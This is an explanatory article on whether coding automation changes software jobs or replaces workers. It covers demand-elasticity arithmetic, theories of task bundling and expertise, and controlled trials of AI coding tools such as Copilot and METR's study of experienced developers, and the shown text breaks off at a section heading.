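# Software Jobs Under Coding Automation: Whether the Work Changes or the Workers Do

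## Tasks, roles, headcount and people: what can change when coding is automated

Software development is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Until recently people typed nearly all of the code themselves. That began to change in 2021, when GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. The change sped up once companies began to sell coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step software tasks on their own. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported by spring 2026 that its agent wrote most of the code produced inside the company.

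How coding automation affects software workers is an open question. They might keep their jobs but do different work. Other people might replace them while the number of jobs holds steady, or the number of jobs might fall.

Much of the argument about coding automation fails to distinguish between tasks, roles, headcount and people, which can change independently. A *task* is one unit of work, such as writing a function, reviewing a change or agreeing a requirement. A *role* is a bundle of tasks under one job title, such as product manager. *Headcount* is the number of people a firm or an industry employs, whoever they are. *People* are the particular individuals who hold the jobs at a given time.

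A layoff at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, shows how easily changes in tasks and headcount are confused. In April 2026 Snap cut about 1,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. The 65% describes a task and the 1,000 describes headcount, and neither figure explains the other. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out that the cuts followed an activist investor's campaign for lower costs. They add that about 150 of the lost jobs were in various roles in a single augmented-reality division, whereas cuts driven by AI should have affected programmers across the whole company.

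Task displacement happens when a machine takes over a task that people did, and it can occur without anyone losing a job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, gives a small example. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents got good at fixing them, and one team dropped the sessions to work on other improvements. This change in the team's mix of tasks is called task recomposition. Worker displacement is a much stronger claim. It means that a person loses a job because the employer no longer needs the work that person did.

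### A team of 100

Suppose a software team has 100 people, and every year 10 leave and the firm hires 10 others. If everyone is equally likely to leave, 90 of the original members remain after one year, 81 after two, about 73 after three and about 66 after four. The team still has 100 people, but about 34 of them are new. The firm has hired 40 people over the four years, and about six of them have also left. In real firms, recent recruits tend to leave sooner than long-serving staff, so a few more of the original members would probably remain.

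Now suppose agents take over the routine coding, and the firm still wants 100 people but needs them to do something else, such as specifying work for agents and checking the results. It could retrain its staff. It could wait for people to leave and replace them with people who have different skills. Or it could dismiss 34 people in the spring and hire 34 others by the autumn.

Headcount is 100 in every case, and replacing people through turnover can even produce the same staff list as dismissing them and hiring others. The difference is large for the 34 who left, because turnover lets them go when it suits them, often to another job, whereas dismissal ends their income on a date the employer chose. Narayanan and Kapoor interpret some announced "AI layoffs" at firms that sell AI, such as IBM and SAP, as dismissal combined with hiring elsewhere in the company, which moves headcount from older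 functions to the fastest-growing product line.

The change in headcount equals hires minus separations, which include everyone who quits, retires or is dismissed. Economists call these two factors the hiring margin and the separation margin. If the team of 100 stops hiring, it shrinks to 66 in four years without a single dismissal. If it replaces half of those who leave, it shrinks to about 81. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI acts mostly on the hiring margin because dismissals require severance pay, hurt morale and remove the people whose knowledge of the system makes the agents useful, while ordinary turnover brings a firm to the same size in a few years.

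During a hiring freeze, incumbents (workers already in the occupation) keep their jobs, but entrants looking for their first job find fewer openings. This is why the fall in young workers' employment in payroll data has drawn so much attention. Harm can also vary by skill. If the firm fills its 40 vacancies only with experienced engineers, headcount stays stable but new graduates lose out, a pattern known as skill-based displacement.

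### Programmers, developers, engineers and product managers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers separately from software developers. Roughly, a programmer turns someone else's design into working code, while a developer also works out what the program has to do and how to build it. "Software engineer" is the usual industry title for a developer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that programming has long been shrinking and pays much less than software development. A falling count of programmers therefore does not necessarily mean a falling count of software workers.

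Engineers advance through levels that each firm defines in its own way. A junior engineer writes code for small, well-described tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a field to a form, and a colleague checks it before it goes into the product. Junior engineers also spend much of the week learning how the system works. A mid-level engineer takes a whole feature from written description to release with little supervision, and often writes more code than anyone else on the team. A senior engineer still codes but spends more of the week designing, reviewing other people's changes, investigating failures that nobody else can explain, and helping juniors.

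Researchers seldom have firms' own job grades, so they tend to judge seniority by age in payroll data and by the years of experience required in job advertisements. A 40-year-old who has just changed career is junior by grade and experience but senior by age.

Product managers decide what the software should do and the order in which features are built. In an ordinary week, they talk to customers and sales staff, read usage figures, write down what the next release must include, and agree with engineers on what will have to wait. They usually don't write production code, the code that customers run.

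Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. Agents have shrunk the execution layer. Programmers work almost entirely in that layer and product managers almost entirely on deciding what to build, which is the intuition behind the claim that mid-level engineers have more to fear than product managers. But deciding what to build also involves a lot of writing. In Bhati's phase-by-phase comparison of software work before and after agents, the agent also drafts the specification, and people state the intent.

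Coding also took up less of developers' time than outsiders tend to assume. A 2019 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that it took between 9% and 61%, depending on the study. An agent that made coding instantaneous and sped up nothing else would raise a developer's output by about 10% at the low end and about 2.6-fold at the high end. The share of a company's code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how many developers it needs.

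### What coding agents can do in late 2026

An agent starts from a request in ordinary language. It reads the project's files, plans changes across several of them, runs commands and tests, revises the code when a test fails, and hands over a finished change. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

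AI agents' performance varies a great deal with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's November figures. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a trained model for its users.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test built around professional standards, gives similar results. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks from their own code, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the conditions under which they would accept a change. A solution that breaks a blocking condition scores zero. The best model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has little reason to play agents down, yet it reports that models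 still have trouble working out what a user meant and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. A typical mistake is to fix a bug where the user pointed it out but leave the same bug in neighbouring code.

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as a day of someone's job. The people it timed had no prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and the tasks had clear instructions and answers that a computer could check, both of which most jobs lack. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable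 Tasks* (2026) reports that fast gains continued where success can be checked automatically, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Exposure, and two ways of using AI

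Most forecasts about jobs begin with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. In a later version of the paper, about 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by a model with a simple interface, but the figure rises to just over 46% when software built on the model that exists or is likely to exist is included.

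Other researchers measure how much people actually use AI. Bhati reports that by February 2026, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of the jobs Anthropic sampled, up from 36% in January 2025.

Neither version measures job loss, partly because a person can use AI on the same task either to automate it or to complement their own work. An engineer who tells an agent to write the tests for a change, glances at them and moves on is automating. If she asks the agent to explain an unfamiliar part of the system and then writes the fix herself, the use is complementary. In logs from open-source developers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, understanding existing code was the most common purpose, at 19% of requests, against 13% for generating new code. Those developers had volunteered to be logged, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

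Whether a tool automates engineers' work or complements it does not by itself determine whether jobs are lost. A tool that only helps engineers may still let 80 of them do the work of 100. Whether the firm then keeps 80 or 100 depends on how much more software its customers buy as the price falls.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Tasks | Roles | Headcount | Particular people |
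|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Assume which tasks AI does | Predict which gain or lose | Predict a rise or fall, given an assumed response of demand | Usually treat workers of one type as identical |
| Controlled experiments | Time and quality on a set task | Nothing | Nothing | Differences between participants over hours or weeks |
| Workplace records | What people do before and after a tool arrives | Some shifts of work between roles | At most, one firm's | Only while they stay |
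| Official statistics | Very little | Broad occupations | The best national count | Very little |
| Payroll records | Nothing | Job titles, where recorded | Monthly, for the payroll provider's clients | Age and pay, until they leave for a non-client |
| Job postings | Duties and skills employers ask for | Roles employers want to fill | A hint only | Nothing |
| Hiring and layoff records by role | Nothing | Joiners and leavers in each | Both margins, at some firms | Who left, rarely where they went |
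| Studies that follow individuals | Little | Occupation before and after | Depends on coverage | Later jobs, pay and time out of work |

Experiments give the strongest evidence about cause and effect but the least direct evidence about employment. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same task, the experiment could not show whether an employer would respond by taking on more projects or employing fewer people. It also had no group working without AI.

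Official counts of occupations can change even when nobody is hired or dismissed. If a firm changes a programmer's title to software developer, the statistics show one fewer programmer and one more developer. Job postings measure employment even less directly, since one advertisement can lead to five hires or none.

Layoff records miss jobs that disappear when companies don't replace people who leave. A company that shrinks from 100 engineers to 66 this way has no layoff to report. The reasons employers give for layoffs are also unreliable. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies filing notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso, and Narayanan and Kapoor put its share at 46 of roughly 25,000 laid-off workers. In public, employers are tempted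 to overstate AI's role. In a survey Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial problems.

Researchers need records that follow the same person between employers to distinguish a developer who left a job in March and started another in April from one who is still looking in December. Tax and social-insurance registers contain such records in some countries, but researchers usually get them a year or more late, so most of the data available so far predates the agents of late 2026.

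## Economic theory of automated coding and employment

Technology seldom takes over a whole job at once, so economists who study automation usually start with individual tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard model in a 2019 paper. As the economist Joshua Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, they distinguish task displacement from a reinstatement effect, in which innovation creates new tasks at which people have the advantage. Automation also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and the firm then needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Economists call this the productivity effect.

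If agents take over writing database queries at a software company, engineers lose those hours of work. But features then cost less to build, so customers order more of them, and somebody still has to agree with each customer on what the feature should do and check that it does it. New work also appears, such as writing the automatic checks that every agent-made change must pass. The lost hours reduce employment while the extra features and new work increase it, so theory alone doesn't determine whether total employment rises or falls.

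The theory is even less informative about individuals. In the task model, each task goes to the machine or group of workers with the comparative advantage in it. The usual result, as Autor and Thompson (2025) describe it in *Expertise*, is that workers who lose tasks to machines receive a smaller share of output, which lowers their pay unless the productivity gain is large enough to make up for it. Because the model treats workers within a group as interchangeable, it can show engineers as a group doing less coding and more reviewing, but not whether the people who used to code are the ones who now review.

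*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) distinguishes the amount of software a firm produces, the hours each task takes, and how the firm divides tasks among roles and seniority levels. More production raises the firm's demand for labour, and faster work lowers it. Even if these effects cancel out, a new division of tasks can change which workers the firm wants.

### A team of 100 when coding gets four times faster

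A little arithmetic shows how cheaper software and lost coding hours combine. Suppose each unit of software needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, so that extra coding can't make up for a missing specification or a skipped review. Measure labour so that one unit of software takes one unit of labour before AI arrives. Coding takes up a share *s* of that labour and other work takes up 1 − *s*. If AI makes coding *g* times faster and leaves the other work alone, the labour needed per unit falls to

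L = 1 − s + s/g

Now suppose the price of software follows its labour cost, so the price also falls to L times its old level. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If *e* is constant, customers buy L^(−e) times as much software as before. Employment is the quantity of software multiplied by the labour in each unit, so it changes by the factor

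L^(−e) × L = L^(1 − e)

Following Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, price is the wage divided by productivity, and employment is demand divided by productivity. When automation reduces the labor needed per unit of output, employment falls if the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is below 1, rises if *e* is above 1, and does not change if *e* is exactly 1.

If coding is 40% of the labour of a 100-person team and AI makes it four times faster, L is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Each worker then produces 43% more, in line with the gains of 30%, 50% or more that TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, cites from case studies of developers.

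| | Software produced | Coding jobs | Other jobs | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| e = 0.5 | 120 | 12 | 72 | 84 |
| e = 1 | 143 | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| e = 1.5 | 171 | 17 | 102 | 120 |

(Rounding leaves the last row one short.)

At an elasticity of 1, headcount is unchanged, but coding falls from 40 full-time jobs to 14 and other work rises from 60 to 86. The equivalent of 26 full-time workers must therefore switch to other work or be replaced by people who can do it. At an elasticity of 1.5, the team gains 20 people but still loses 23 coding jobs. To keep all 40 coding jobs, customers would have to buy four times as much software, which takes an elasticity of about 3.9, and the team would grow to 280 people.

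How the 26 jobs affect people depends on how the team divided its coding. If all 100 members spent two days a week coding and three days on other work, they now code for about 0.7 of a day and do other work for 4.3. Everyone's week has changed, but in principle nobody has to leave. If 40 people did nothing but code, 26 of them need a different job. The two teams have the same headcount and task totals as each other, both before and after the change.

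### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Prices may fall by less than the formula assumes. A firm with little competition might keep its old price and pocket the saving. It would then sell no more software than before and need only 70 people, whatever the elasticity. Labour is also only part of what customers pay for. If it makes up half the price, a 30% fall in labour cost lowers the price by 15%, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the team shrinks to 89, where the simple formula gave 120. Much software also has no price, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, most software engineers work in-house at firms outside the software industry. For them, the elasticity describes how many more projects a bank or a hospital approves when each one costs less.

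The share of developers' time spent coding also affects how much employment changes, but not whether it rises or falls. Estimates of that share run from 9% to 61%. If coding became four times faster and the elasticity were 0.5, a team of 100 would shrink to 97 at the low end of that range and to 74 at the high end. At an elasticity of 1.5, it would grow to 104 and 136, respectively.

Fixed proportions are probably the weakest assumption, because code from an agent may need more checking than code from a colleague. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in which agents raised the number of lines written eight-fold but releases by only 30%. In the formula, an eight-fold speed-up and 30% more output would fit a coding share of about 26%, but they would also fit a larger share combined with extra review. The formula may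 also overstate the work needed per unit, since agents now draft specifications and write tests. If they halved the non-coding work per unit, L would be 0.4, and the team would fall to 63 people at an elasticity of 0.5 or grow to 158 at 1.5.

Most of the disagreement about software jobs is about *e*, the elasticity of demand for software. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it is high. They argue that farm work collapsed under mechanisation because people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold and the number of American programmers has risen from almost none around 1950 to millions today. But other industries had similar records before their employment fell. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) follows US textiles, steel and cars over two centuries. Manufacturing jobs grew alongside productivity for a century or more because demand was highly elastic, but once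 demand was satiated, further productivity gains reduced employment. The long boom in programming is what one would expect whether or not demand for software eventually becomes satiated.

There are hints that demand for some kinds of software is closer to its limit than demand for others. In the mobile app part of the GitHub study, people did not use the resulting apps any more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that consumer apps compete for a fixed pool of attention, while businesses still have plenty of processes that software could take over. That seems plausible, but *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a paper on AI and software production, leaves open the empirical question of whether cheaper production will expand total demand more than proportionately.

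Elasticity also depends on the time horizon. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) think elastic demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Firms can stop hiring within a quarter. If the elasticity were 0.5 for the first few years and 1.5 eventually, the team of 100 would shrink to 84 and later grow to 120, but the 36 people hired later might not include the 16 who left.

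Finally, the formula assumes that everyone earns the same wage and that any worker can do any task. If few people can review agents' work well, their pay rises, so software prices fall less and demand grows less. Three recent theories drop the second assumption, and they differ on which workers can switch tasks.

### Whether coding was the expert part of the job

Autor and Thompson start from two occupations that lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost tasks such as recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, and were left with problem-solving that takes specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing.

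In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker must be able to do every task left in the occupation, and people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, and more. Automating the easy tasks therefore raises the expertise needed to enter the occupation, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. Automating the hard tasks lowers the expertise needed, and newcomers push pay down. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern of pay and employment moving in opposite directions across 303 occupations, using the rarity of the words in task descriptions to measure expertise.

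The effect of coding agents on a mid-level engineer depends heavily on whether writing code was the hard part of the job. Suppose the engineer builds a new payments page. If the code mostly follows known patterns, the agent takes over the easy part, and the engineer still has to judge how the page should fit into the wider system and whether the agent's version is safe to release. The job then requires more skill, so engineers who can do it earn more, while those who were good at producing patterns and little else no longer qualify. But if the code was the part that took years to learn, and what remains is explaining what the page should do and trying it out, product managers and analysts can do the work too. The engineer may keep a job but earn less.

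Coding agents probably take over both simple and expert tasks within the same week, since some code is routine and some is very hard. Coding is the most demanding thing a junior engineer does but a supporting task for many senior engineers, so the same agent could lower the expertise required in junior jobs and raise it in senior ones. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson write that removing simple tasks "winnows out less expert workers" while raising the value of the expertise that remains.

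The evidence has a gap that matters for software. The model assumes the elasticity of demand is above 1, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen simply because productivity rose and demand for bookkeeping did not. Their data also track occupations over four decades rather than individual clerks.

Ranking workers on a single scale of expertise is also a simplification. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a portfolio of skills for particular tasks and let workers choose the occupation where that portfolio is worth most. When AI changes the mix of tasks in an exposed occupation, some workers leave it with lower pay while others stay and gain. Two mid-level engineers on the same grade can therefore fare differently if one writes fast, clean code but dreads meetings,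 and the other is a mediocre coder who is very good at finding out what a customer needs.

### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models how AI's effect on a job depends on the cost of separating the task AI can do from the rest of the work. The job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other. When separation is cheap, the bundle of tasks is weak, so the firm takes the task out and the human job narrows. Employment then falls if demand for the product is inelastic enough, so the *e* of the simple formula matters here too. When separation is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI raises the worker's output without displacing anyone.

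In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives the example of travel agents, whose task of booking flights was easy to separate from the job. US travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000, but average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano attributes the rise to the surviving agents moving upmarket. Some of it may instead come from low-paid agents leaving, which raises the average even if no remaining agent earns more.

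Garicano identifies three things that make a bundle of tasks strong, and a mid-level engineer's job has some of each. First, demand for tasks can be unpredictable, as when a customer reports a slow page and the cause turns out to be a flaw in the database design. Second, doing one task can make a person better at another, as when writing part of a system helps an engineer work out why it fails. Third, joint work makes it hard to assign blame. If an agent writes a faulty payment feature from a product manager's specification and an engineer approves it, the firm and its customers want to know who is responsible.

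*The import of cross-task productivity* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) gives a software example of how learning from one task can help with another. An engineer spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 debugging. An LLM takes over the coding, but people are better at debugging code they wrote themselves. If debugging the LLM's code takes 50% longer, the 20 hours saved on coding are partly offset by 10 more hours of debugging.

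Other software jobs are much easier to split into separate tasks. *The AI job loss story is all about bundles* (Financial Times, 2026) places contractors and junior hires in weak bundles because they mainly write code to someone else's specification. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports Garicano saying in a talk that AI was already becoming able to do this sort of task alone, such as a single function in a well-specified program. A mid-level engineer who works from a manager's detailed tickets is in much the same position as the contractor. One who also talks to customers and gets called when the system fails at night has a much stronger bundle, though the two may have the same title and salary.

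Firms can also change which tasks they bundle into a job. After agents take over coding, a company might merge the rest of the engineer's job with the product manager's, or split it between someone who writes specifications and someone who reviews code. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a strong bundle can protect a top job while the firm eliminates the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a company might keep a senior engineer who reads every change before release but cut the people who used to write those changes.

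*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason why being better than AI at one step might not protect a worker. It models production as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can carry out in a row. Suppose an agent can write a feature, test it and repair it, but an engineer would do the testing better. Handing the work over partway through takes time, so a firm may prefer to let the agent do all three steps and pay one person to look at the result, possibly someone less skilled than the engineer.

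### O-ring automation

Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, describes production in which every step must go well for the product to be worth anything. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply together. If a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus effect.

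In the model Imas works through in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks and does each with quality *ah/n*, where *a* is the worker's productivity. Output is the product of the *n* qualities. If machines take over *k* tasks and do them with quality θ, the worker has *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours for each remaining task, and output becomes θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

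Suppose a mid-level engineer spends eight hours a week on each of five tasks: agreeing the requirement, designing the change, writing the code, writing the tests, and checking and releasing the result. If an agent takes over the code and the tests, which are 40% of the week, the engineer can spend a little over 13 hours on each of the other three tasks. Each of those is then done 1.67 times as well, and because the gains multiply, output rises to about 4.6 times its previous level if the agent matches the engineer's quality. Output would still rise as long as the agent wrote code and tests at least 47% as well as the engineer.

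A 4.6-fold gain is unrealistic because it assumes that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. A requirement that took 13 hours to agree is unlikely to be 67% better than one that took eight, and the engineer also has to spend some of the freed time supervising the agent. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Human tasks become bottlenecks, and their value rises with that of the work that depends on them. Pay can rise as a result, and exposure scores, which add up a job's automatable tasks, overstate displacement. Because the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, bad automation of one task also reduces the value of the rest. An agent that fixes a bug in one place but leaves it in the next file, as agents in Cognition's tests did, can spoil a feature however well the engineer designed it.

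Higher value per worker doesn't guarantee more workers. Imas imagines ten people who each make one calculator a day and then become ten times as productive. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, one person can make them all and the other nine lose their jobs.

Imas also stresses the number of tasks left. Suppose it costs a firm $10 million to automate one more task. If 19 others still need a person, the firm saves part of that person's time. If it is the last one, the firm saves the whole salary. A programmer who only turns designs into code has few tasks and is close to full automation, while an engineer with five tasks is further from it. Jobs with more tasks can still reach that point quickly, however. A reader replied to Imas that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value, because firms have little reason to automate the last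 tasks until nearly all the others are automated. Gans makes the milder claim that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on pay is harder to predict, because the firm has an alternative to the worker.

### Why engineers might stay, and which ones

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that engineers will stay because coding has always been only part of the job. They think the bottlenecks are deciding and delivering, which both take a deep understanding of the code and the business, so making execution instant and perfect would now change little. The example of the team of 100 partly supports this. Making coding four times faster lowers L from 1 to 0.7, and making it instant lowers L only to 0.6.

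They also argue that the remaining work won't shrink, because once a firm can leave a decision to AI, its competitors can too. The decision then stops giving anyone an edge, and people move on to harder ones. They think unreliable agents make it reckless to release important software that nobody has tested or understood, and that law and professional norms can keep people accountable for delivery even if the agents improve. The engineer ends up something like a crane operator, controlling the machine that does the lifting. They draw support from Fred Brooks, who argued 40 years ago in *No Silver Bullet* that better tools remove only the accidental difficulties of software, because specifying the correct behaviour is hard in itself.

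This is a good argument that the work will continue to exist, but a weaker one about how many people it needs. Someone must answer for every release, but one person might be able to answer for two or ten. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that supervision is slow and tiring, and mention the developer Simon Willison, who reports that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. That describes agents in mid-2026. If better agents need less watching, the other work per unit of software falls, and the number of engineers again depends on elasticity.

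Narayanan and Kapoor also expect software work to stay with people who have software skills. The alternative is that lawyers, for example, might use agents to build legal software themselves. In Autor and Thompson's terms, agents would then have removed the expert part of programming. People hoped for the same from FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but it never happened because the barrier was judgement rather than syntax. The comparison is useful but not decisive, since a COBOL user still had to write every line of the program.

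Even if software jobs survive automation, the people who hold them now may not keep them. Rutt, in *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, thinks total employment may rise but doesn't expect every current developer to keep a job. Someone who writes clean, careful Java may be poor at specifying constraints for an AI and auditing what it produces, and Rutt thinks years of experience don't determine who has those skills. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that today's engineers may not be the ones to fill the new roles, and expect the winners and losers to depend on the type of firm, geography, seniority and speed of adaptation.

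Current staff do have one advantage because they already understand the system. A newcomer would need months to learn why the payments code makes an exception for one country, while the engineer who wrote the exception already knows. But if people gain that understanding mainly by writing code, engineers will gain less of it as agents write more, and today's mid-level engineers may lose part of their advantage over time.

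Time pressure also affects who stays. Suppose that, in the version of the team where 40 people only code, 10% of staff leave every year, demand has an elasticity of 1 and the firm needs 14 coders. If the firm relied on voluntary departures, it would take ten years to get down to 14. If it wanted the new mix within two years, it would still have about 32 coders by then, 18 too many. Over the same two years, departures and growth would open about 37 posts in other work, twice as many as the surplus coders would need. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, with the team shrinking to 84, there would be about 23 openings for 20 surplus coders. At that rate of turnover the firm would have room for all of them, so it would dismiss coders only if it judged that they couldn't do the new work, or that someone from outside could do it sooner or for less.

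## Controlled experiments with coding AI

The calculation for the team of 100 assumed that AI made coding four times faster. The cleanest way to measure AI's actual effect on speed is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly choose which developers or tasks get AI. Keen developers often adopt new tools first, so without random assignment, researchers could mistake the effect of keenness for an effect of the tool.

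### The first Copilot trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial run in May and June 2022, just before GitHub made Copilot generally available. The researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages. Forty-five got Copilot and 50 did not. The work counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests, and faster workers earned more. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time, averaging 71 minutes compared with 161. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

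*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, calls the figure from this short exercise the most repeated productivity number in the literature it covers. Three of the four researchers who ran the exercise worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. Each extra year of experience reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, though the estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). But programmers aged 25 to 44 saved more time than other age groups, so experience and age, the usual stand-ins for seniority, gave conflicting results.

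*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, had a much larger sample of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, giving Copilot to some engineers before others, and the researchers analysed the data. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague usually checks before they are added to the main code. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Results also varied between companies.

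The two trials report their results in different units, so *Vibe Coding* understates the gap when it treats the later figure as roughly half the earlier one. Someone who needs 55.8% less time per task can do 126% more tasks, which makes the gap closer to five-fold. Much of it may come from the time developers spend on work other than coding. If coding takes 40% of a developer's time and Copilot cuts that part by 55.8%, the whole job takes 22% less time and output rises by 29%, close to what Cui and colleagues measured. This is only a rough check, because the same calculation gives a 5% rise if coding takes 9% of the time and a 52% rise if it takes 61%.

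Less experienced developers at the three companies were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes the developers who gained more as having short tenure. Tenure is time at the company, so an engineer with 15 years of experience who joined last spring has short tenure.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

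*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both kinds of trial. It argues that a basic HTTP server is unlike most software work, and that the models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. It also argues that pull requests are an unreliable measure because developers using AI might split the same work into more of them.

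In METR's trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

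Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists had predicted savings of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the regression

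log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's own forecast of the time needed without it. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well. It disappeared on tasks where they had expected AI to save the most time, so they had some sense of where it would help.

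Lack of practice with Cursor might explain part of the slowdown. The one developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI. But a second developer later corrected their reported prior use to more than 100 hours. Including that developer changes the estimate for experienced users from a 25% time saving to about zero. The study had 16 participants, so one person can greatly change a subgroup's result.

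### Developers who won't work without AI

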